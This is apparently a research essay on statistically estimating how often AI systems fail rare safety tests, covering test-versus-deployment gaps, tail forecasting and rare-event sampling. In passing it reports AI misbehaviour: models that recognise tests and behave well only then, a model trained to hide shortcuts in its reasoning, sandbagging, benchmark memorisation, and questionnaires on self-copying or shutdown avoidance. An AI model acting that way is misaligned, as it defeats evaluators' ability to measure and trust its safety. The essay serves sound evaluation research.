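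A single failure can also greatly reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by intervening without cause (a false alarm) or by missing a hazard. If its log records a failure without saying which kind, a conservative assessor can eventually regain confidence from further clean operation. If the log shows a false alarm, confidence can fall to zero and stay there. The assessor's stated beliefs may allow for the possibility that a sufficiently reliable monitor never gives false alarms, in which case one false alarm proves that this monitor isn't reliable enough. Assuming a small minimum rate for each kind of failure avoids this collapse. Without that assumption, an assessor might reach a more favourable verdict from the vaguer log simply because the log omits the type of failure.

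### When the tests differ from use

The zero-failure bound applies to the mixture of conditions in the tests. If a condition occurs in one in 1,000 uses but never appears in the tests, a system could fail every time it occurs, or a million times in a billion uses, and still have a perfect test record. Sampling tests at random from real use helps cover common conditions but not very rare ones. A condition that occurs in one in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 random tests.

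*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND estimate. Strigini considers the estimate's conclusion right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, but notes that it assumes neither the car nor how people use it changes.

Engineers often allow for differences between test conditions and real use by testing under harsher conditions than they expect. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this reasoning is much weaker for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than when some identifiable stress becomes too great. Passing a difficult test doesn't guarantee that software will handle an easier case, so testers can't make up for unrepresentative tests just by making them harder.

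Safety tests for language models can differ from real use in almost every respect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In their example, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at that company would receive a stream of chat messages, emails and files, with the news of its replacement among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. It would have to notice the news and work out what it meant, and it could act with software tools instead of answering "yes" or "no".

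Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether answers to such questions predict what agents do. Until someone shows that they do, 1,000 safe answers support an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of unsafe answers to similar questions, but no bound on the rate of unsafe actions. Better tests would narrow this gap, but Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can close it for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited.

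### When failures cluster

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 1,000 tests consist of 20 scenarios, each with 50 slightly different wordings, and a model that fails one wording of a scenario fails them all. The tester then has only 20 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 14%. Results in real test sets are usually partly correlated, so the number of tests alone isn't enough to calculate the bound.

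Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used conservative Bayesian inference to study an assessor who isn't sure whether test results are independent. The assessor starts out 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Each passed test raises confidence if the assessor assumes independence, but if the assessor gives any weight to the possibility of clustered failures, confidence rises at first and eventually starts to fall, even though the program is still passing every test.

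A long record without failures becomes suspicious. A program that fails independently once in 100,000 demands has only about a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests in a row. A worse program whose successes come in one unbroken run would be almost as likely to pass a million tests as ten. In practice, such a run could mean that the tests were unusually easy or that the testers' checks missed failures. A few isolated failures show that the successes don't form one unbroken run, so they can leave the assessor more confident in the end than a perfect record would.

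The decline depends on a very pessimistic prior, and it doesn't occur when software is simple enough for the assessor to give real weight to the possibility that it has no faults. Few would do so for a driverless car or a language model. Testers of these systems could plant known faults to see whether their checks catch them. They would learn more from this than from another million easy passes.

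### When developers tune to the test

The calculations so far also assume that the developer finished the system before seeing the tests. Suppose a developer instead builds 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and gives each one a separate 100-item test that allows one failure. Each version has a 19% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is almost 99%. The developer can then release a version that did pass its test but is no safer than the other 19.

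Developers can tune a model to a test without meaning to, especially if the test is public. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software problems, and a model passes an item if automated tests accept its fix. Its 500 items come from 12 open-source projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. Companies used the benchmark for a year and a half to advertise new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to another benchmark.

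One reason was that training data included problems and solutions from the benchmark, so a model could pass an item by remembering the answer. The other was that some of the automated tests were faulty. OpenAI audited the items that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct fixes. Memorised answers raise a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so nobody can work out the true failure rate from the score alone. Scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the announcement, and it is unclear how much of that gain reflected better programming.

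Training can also hide a model's behavior from testers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, but more often took them without saying so. A test that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have shown an improvement.

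Outside testers with new, unpublished items can guard against much of this, but they seem to be rare in safety research. In a pilot study, Navaie looked for an independent replication, audit or outside attack test in ten papers on AI alignment and found none. Under the zero-failure bound, that result is compatible with a true share of up to about 26% of papers having one, and Navaie's slightly different method gives 28%. He coded the papers alone, and a larger study is under way.

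### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model recognises 90% of safety tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all 1,000 tests, only about 100 of the passes are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is then about 3%, ten times what a tester would report by counting all 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the passes put no bound on that rate.

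Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list it among the reasons a model's behaviour in a test may not carry over to real situations, and say that most benchmarks face this problem. Navaie argues that an apparent pass may itself be evidence that a model is hiding unsafe behaviour, which is true only in a limited sense. A pass makes an openly unsafe model less likely, so the two remaining explanations, a safe model and a deceptive one, both become more likely. But if both would pass every time, passing doesn't change the odds between them, however many tests the evaluators run.

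Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise, for example by using honeypots, situations in which a model appears to have a chance to do harm unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart think honeypots are useful for catching bad behaviour but are weak proof of good behaviour, since a sophisticated model might recognise them too. They also doubt that further training on a dangerous task will always expose a model that deliberately does badly. It might work for skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting a known type of software flaw, but not for attacks that no human has discovered, because evaluators have no examples to train on.

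## Forecasting the worst deployment failures from evaluation scores

When a system passes every test, testers can learn more by also recording a risk score, a continuous measure of how close the system came to failing on each input. In AAA's braking trials, the score could be the gap left between the bumper and the dummy, with a smaller gap meaning more risk. If the scores follow a regular pattern, testers can extend it to inputs riskier than any they tried and forecast failures before seeing one.

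### Elicitation probability

Language models suit this approach because their answers are partly random. A model usually draws each word from a set of likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour the testers are worried about. In this section, a model passes when its answer does not show that behaviour. After a single pass, the prompt's elicitation probability could be zero, one in a million or one in ten.

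Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B always chose the most likely next word, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When each model generated 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Both figures may be too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will wrongly flag some of so many answers.

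According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often a model will misbehave, but these estimates become imprecise when the misbehaviour is rare enough. A developer then has to extrapolate its frequency.

### The shape of a tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many kinds of data approach a bell curve. Suppose testers keep only the risk scores above a high threshold and measure how far each one exceeds it. For a wide range of data, these excesses approach a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

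share of excesses larger than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the unit of measurement, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives one that ends at a maximum score.

Suppose a system passes if its risk score exceeds the threshold on at most 1% of inputs. Three systems that each exceed it on exactly 1% would all pass, even if their tails differ. If the first has an exponential tail, about 0.00005 of its excesses go more than ten scale units above the threshold, so it passes that level about once in 2.2 million inputs. If the second has ξ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.028, or about once in 3,600 inputs. If the third has ξ = −0.1, it never passes that level.

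The shape parameter ξ also determines whether the average loss is finite. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, a condition that *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) also relies on. If ξ is 1 or more, expected shortfall is infinite, and the average of any finite sample is misleading.

Estimating the shape is difficult because extreme scores are scarce. A lower threshold includes more scores, but the formula may not describe them well. Zhou (2026) shows in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that the estimate can mislead. Zhou used an automated classifier to rate the toxicity of text written by language models, and fitted the formula to the highest 5% of ratings. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916.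 A standard check of how well the curve fitted the data had found no problem in the pilot.

The classifier's scale caused another error. Its ratings cannot exceed 1, and the most toxic texts clustered just below that limit. Estimates of ξ for four models ranged from 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the ratings to a scale without a ceiling and raised the threshold, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

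Zhou also gives an approximate standard error for the shape, (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. For an exponential tail and ten such scores, the error is about 0.32. Ten scores therefore can't reliably distinguish the two systems in the example above, even though one reaches the extreme level 600 times as often as the other.

### Extending a line through the highest scores

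Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid estimating the shape by assuming that the tail is exponential on a suitable scale. The team, mostly from Anthropic, begins by finding the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set. It converts each p into a risk score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher ψ means a riskier query. Taking the logarithm twice gives a scale with no upper or lower limit, so any forecast of ψ converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

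The next step is to rank the queries by ψ and estimate how rare each of the highest scores is. In a set of m queries, roughly a share i/(m + 1) of all possible queries should score at least as high as the one ranked i-th. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as ψ rises:

ln(share) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The riskiest of n deployment queries should have about the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ:

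ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to ψ, which is equivalent to multiplying the logarithm of p by a constant. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 0.0001, or 10^(−4), and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001, or 10^(−3). The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and the line predicts that it will do so again with every further factor of ten. (This example draws the line through two points for simplicity.)

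| Number of queries | Exponent of p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | about 0.006 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | about 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | about 0.05 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no failure. The forecast suggests that a million users would include someone whose query causes a failure one time in 20. If the same trend continued, the riskiest of about 100 billion queries would cause a failure half the time.

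The straight line is an assumption, because extreme value theory shows that many distributions have such tails but not that elicitation probabilities do. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power grows. Trying more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so it may follow a similar law. They present this as intuition, and their main support for the line is that it forecasts well.

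### How accurate the forecasts were

The largest experiment tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics to try to elicit the information. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, before its training as an assistant. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with a lognormal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the ψ scores and so depends mainly on ordinary queries.

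They forecast two other quantities. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. The errors below are average distances between forecast and outcome in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

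| | Line through the ten highest scores | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on every measure, and it less often forecast too low, the error that gives a developer false confidence. Its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, which implies that the rest missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the line's average error fell from 2.0 to 1.3, while the baseline's barely changed. Forecasts for the largest deployment sets have the least support, because 100,000 queries per topic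 allow only one trial for each topic and model when the deployment set has 50,000 or more.

For most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, word for word. A computer can calculate this in a single pass, but a model can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but newer methods reduce the amount needed. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which samples rare answers more often and then corrects for the oversampling, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes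 feeding its own estimates of individual probabilities into the forecasts.

Another experiment used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered them under 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation has made the bad choice the likelier one. In those cases the advantage over the baseline was smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does with more open-ended prompts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object to questionnaires for the same reason.

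Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose whether a hypothetical tester with a fixed budget should generate attacks with a cheap model or a better but more expensive one. Choosing by forecast identified the more productive model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

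### How far the line can extend

The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work there too, because the extra distance is fairly short on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has checked this against a real deployment of that size, and a slight bend in the tail would cause larger errors the further the forecast extrapolates.

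The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the evaluation queries, which isn't true of attackers who adapt to the model. Even changes in wording that are not designed as attacks can have large effects. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's elicitation probability was about one in seven million with the original wording and about one in 700 with the riskiest rewording. An evaluation set with only one wording of each request would miss this variation.

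Angell and colleagues then used the scores of 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was easier than the problem a developer faces, because the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first and the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why forecasts from the line go wrong. Apart from a remainder that is small for some kinds of tail, the forecast minus the actual highest score is

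error = noise + curvature − missing inputs

The noise comes from not knowing how rare the evaluation scores are. The method treats the highest of 44 scores as one that 1 in 45 queries would reach, but by chance it may be a score that 1 in 20 or 1 in 500 would reach. The highest deployment score also depends on chance. For a given number of evaluation and deployment queries, the noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scaling factor. On average, it usually makes the forecast too high. If deployment is ten times larger than the evaluation, the average forecast on a perfectly straight tail would be correct for 2.2 times as many deployment queries. This factor rises to 4.6 when deployment is 100 times larger and 9.6 when it is 1,000 times larger. This fits Jones and colleagues' observation that their forecasts were slightly too high, and increasingly so as they extrapolated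 further. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this average bias, but the scatter around it remains.

The curvature term arises when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line, as they do near a ceiling, and too low if they rise faster. The missing-inputs term arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

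The forecasts often failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts that WildChat's moderation data mark as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model and deployment size, they made 200 forecasts, each from 44 randomly drawn evaluation prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Choosing the worst size exaggerates the typical error, and an offensive first word is a mild failure. Larger models were no more predictable. The actual highest probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest Gemma model, 5 times for the next smallest and 246 times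 for the largest.

A developer can't fix this by always raising the forecast, because the direction of the error depends on what the developer measures. On WildChat prompts in general, Schwarzer and Niekum tried five other risk scores, including reply length and toxicity rating, and the average forecast was too high for four of them. Several of these scores seem to have a ceiling, which the line used to forecast them lacks.

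### A rare kind of prompt

Inputs missing from the evaluation set are the hardest of these problems to detect. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a particularly effective kind of attack made up 0.32% of prompts. The evaluation set had 44 prompts and the deployment set had 891. If both are random samples, the probability that the evaluation set contains no such attack is 0.9968^44, or 87%, and the probability that the deployment set contains at least one is 1 − 0.9968^891, or 94%. The attack is therefore absent from the evaluation but present in deployment about 82% of the time, and in those cases the line describes only the milder prompts.

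No one could detect this from the 44 scores, which may even lie on an almost perfect line. By the zero-failure bound, finding no attack of this kind in 44 prompts rules out only that such attacks make up more than about 6.6% of prompts.

A larger evaluation set only partly solves this problem. A tester needs about 935 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of these attacks. One attack is not enough to determine the line, which passes through the ten highest scores, and the tester needs more than 3,000 prompts to expect ten attacks. Even then, a billion-query deployment could contain many kinds of input too rare to appear among those 3,000. If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed.

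### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part. They fit the line to the ten highest evaluation scores, extend it, and measure how far it misses the highest deployment scores. They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error. Using a new split at each step prevents the model from learning to reduce the error on only one split.

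This objective is risky because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. In an early trial without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main safeguard is to use only adjustments that would lower a score. They also measure the risk directly after training, because all inputs share the same parameters and an adjustment for one can still raise the risk on another. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

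The method was tested on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, in a password game where the model must keep a secret word from users who try to extract it. Training with the method on 33 passwords reduced the squared error of forecasts for seven new passwords by a factor of about 60, averaged over ten runs. The forecast probability was typically off by a factor of 57 before training and 1.8 after. Training the model directly to keep the secret reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six, as did correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards.

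The other main test was a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so most evaluation sets of 96 layouts included no such layout. The risk score was how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecasts 14-fold, but training the agent to do better at the task reduced it 15-fold. Predictability training did better only when Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast afterwards, which brought its reduction to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for task training.

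The 60-fold figure is less useful than it sounds. Training also lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, to a level so low that the forecast's accuracy hardly matters. Narrowing the gaps between the highest scores also reduces the error without making the tail straighter. After Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to remove this effect in a harder version of the game, the trained model's forecasts were worse than the original model's.

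A proposed method, minimal-change training, is meant for developers who want an accurate forecast without altering the model much. It lets a score that has fallen too far rise again, up to its original value, and penalises squeezing the top scores together. In the harder game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4, and most of the improvement remained after the rescaling. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the factor was 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. These modest gains are better evidence that training can make a tail easier to forecast, because the models still had risks worth forecasting.

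The toxic prompts also exposed a flaw in an earlier attempt. Schwarzer and Niekum had applied the penalty for changing the model at the start of its private reasoning, but the risk score concerned the first word of its reply. The forecasts improved greatly, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. Directly training the models to avoid offensive words had the same effect. A developer who looked only at the risk scores would have considered these models a success. With the penalty in the right place, models given minimal-change training answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

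A model could also lower its score in the password game by revealing the password later in its reply, since the score covers only the first word. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of its replies, 170 times after the first word. Neither the version trained for predictability nor the one trained directly to keep the secret ever revealed it.

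The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. Its first run barely improved the forecast, partly because the original model output the password so often that failures weren't rare. In the harder game, the average improvement at this size was 131-fold, but the three runs ranged from 6-fold to 224-fold. It is still unknown whether the method works on the much larger models that companies deploy, or for failures that develop over a long conversation or task.

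Training also requires risk scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployment being forecast, so it is most useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small samples. The training data must include the kinds of input that the developer expects to meet. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the original model's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch reduced that error about 59-fold, but the training data included the stronger attacks. A new kind of attack would be missing from the training data, and the forecast would not cover it.

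## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers cannot learn about a kind of failure by extrapolating from ordinary test inputs that never produce it, so they also search for failures directly. In this section, a system passes a trial if the failure they are looking for does not occur.

Finding a failure doesn't show how often it occurs. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, tries 10,000 prompts on a chatbot and gets 500 harmful answers. The chatbot's failure rate in ordinary use isn't 5%, because the team chose prompts it expected to produce harmful answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, argue that developers need to know the frequency of failures to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where to focus fixes and human oversight. To estimate this frequency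 from a search, testers must track how strongly the search favoured dangerous cases.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw harsh cases more often than they occur in use and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of case x in actual use and q(x) is the probability with which the tester draws it, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one:

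estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failures in n trials

Suppose heavy rain falls on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car crashes on 20% of those trips. A tester simulates 1,000 trips, half of them in heavy rain, and sees about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash in 50,000 trips. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about five million simulated trips to see as many crashes.

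Schwarzer and Niekum cite uses of importance sampling including O'Kelly and colleagues' 2018 work on testing autonomous vehicles and Uesato and colleagues' 2019 work on catastrophic failures of AI agents. They also cite Bai and colleagues' 2025 overview of rare-event simulation for AI agents.

### How a poor choice of q hides a failure

Suppose the car also crashes on half of trips with dazzling low sun, which are one in every 1,000 trips. Its true crash rate is then about one in 1,900, or 26 times the estimate. If the tester simulates half the trips in heavy rain and draws the rest in their usual proportions, a test of 1,000 trips has a 78% chance of including no low-sun crash. A tester who finds many crashes in heavy rain might raise the share of heavy-rain trips to 99%, which would increase the chance of missing the low-sun crashes to 99.5%.

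That tester would report one crash in 50,000 trips with a margin of error of about 13%, and nothing in the data would look wrong. Rarely, a low-sun crash would appear with a weight of 100, and the estimate would jump to one crash in ten trips. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are far too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that such undetected underestimates are a danger whenever testers can't see inside the system. They train a neural network to learn which conditions cause failures, then estimate bounds on the failure probability instead of a single value.

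### Sampling a language model's rare answers

For a language model, a case can be a whole answer to a fixed prompt. The model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The weight p/q is also a product, so small differences between p and q compound. If q makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than p does, the answer's weight is about 1/14,000.

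Angell and colleagues sample answers from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, then weight those answers to estimate how often the original would give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate the probability of a harmful answer that occurs about once in 10,000 attempts. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Their estimates match those from direct sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

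Yang and colleagues say this approach needs examples of the harmful behaviour to construct the unsafe versions, and that such examples are scarce when the behaviour is very rare. They instead adjust a copy of the model with a training signal that measures progress toward the behaviour even when it doesn't occur. They also limit how far the copy departs from the original, and tighten the limit when a few samples start to dominate the total weight. Without this limit, training could concentrate on the failures that are easiest to produce, as the tester did with heavy rain.

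Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. In one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, each estimate for events rarer than one in ten million used only 128 samples, and 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. They chose events whose probabilities they could check, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a complex failure such as an agent deleting a company's data.

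In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated, without training a second model, how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Every story continued the same opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. Their procedure cuts a story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours harder text. They ran it with ten strengths of this preference and ten that favoured easier text, then combined the results with weights that cancel the bias.

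For comparison, Dorman and colleagues generated 4.2 million stories directly, using about as many tokens as the biased sampling. The direct sample contained few or none of the hardest texts, while the biased sampling reached texts that were orders of magnitude rarer. But doubling the length of the biased runs changed some of the estimates for the rarest texts by nearly their full value, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

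Many of the texts that scored as hardest to read were nonsense. In one, the model named a character "Trurururu" and then repeated the syllable dozens of times. The readability formula treats long words as difficult, so it rated the gibberish as advanced prose. Anyone who uses a score to guide a search needs to read some of the results, because a high score can come from something other than the failure they are looking for.

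Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman's method on events with known probabilities, and it produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which seldom lead from ordinary text to an isolated group of rare answers.

### Sampling rare inputs

Failures can also come from rare inputs. In 2025, Wu and Hilton published a benchmark for this problem, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reuses. The benchmark uses three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, that receive random inputs of eight kinds and always output the most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often they output a particular token. Wu and Hilton estimated the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in a sample of that size,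 so the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain.

Importance sampling on this benchmark means searching for inputs that make the model output the token. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no such inputs, so the estimate is zero. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who didn't already know the true probability couldn't make this adjustment, and might mistake the zero for evidence of safety.

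### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of likelier steps. It needs a risk score for each run and a set of rising levels, the last of which is the failure itself:

P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the level before it)

Suppose the failure has a probability of one in a million. A tester makes 1,000 random runs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and sets level 1 at the lowest score among them. The tester then makes 900 new runs by slightly changing the ones kept, and rejects any change that takes a run below level 1. The best 100 of the 1,000 kept and new runs define level 2, and so on. A run that has reached one level has a probability of about 0.1 of reaching the next, so six stages reach a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after 5,500 runs.

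A direct estimate with a 10% error requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs. The 5,500 staged runs would give an error of at least 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 30,000 runs. The 23% and 30,000 figures assume that the runs in each stage are independent. In practice, many descend from the same few earlier runs, so the error is larger.

Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image-recognition networks in 2019. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies it to chatbots that outsiders can access only through prompts. The prompts are random strings of tokens, and a reply counts as a failure if it reaches 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the replies to the first 1,000 prompts were longer than 878 tokens. The cutoffs for the longest tenth in the next two stages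 were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set of replies reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 replies, and sending 3,700 random prompts without splitting would probably have produced only one or two failures.

The team compared splitting with direct sampling in four other settings, and the average estimates agreed within the margin of error. The team makes no claim about how accurate splitting is for events much rarer than the ones in those settings.

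*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also tests splitting on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, but it varies the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text. The risk score is how close the target token comes to being the model's top-ranked token. The estimates were more scattered than those of an older method that recombines parts of observed activations, but they were centred closer to the truth. The older method tended to estimate too high. Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. The older method did better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily.

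### Heat waves in a climate model

Splitting works only if the risk score shows which runs are heading toward failure. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated week-long summer heat waves over France and the US Midwest in PlaSim, a climate model based on physical equations. Earlier studies used the current temperature as the score. This works for season-long heat, but it poorly predicts a week-long heat wave several weeks away. With this score, the estimated temperatures levelled off for heat waves rarer than about once in 100 years, which falsely suggested that heat waves could get no hotter.

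Lancelin and colleagues replaced the score with forecasts from an AI emulator, a fast neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July. At set times, the emulator forecast each run's temperature in early August, and the algorithm duplicated promising runs and ended others. The emulator only guided the search, so every heat wave in the results came from PlaSim's equations.

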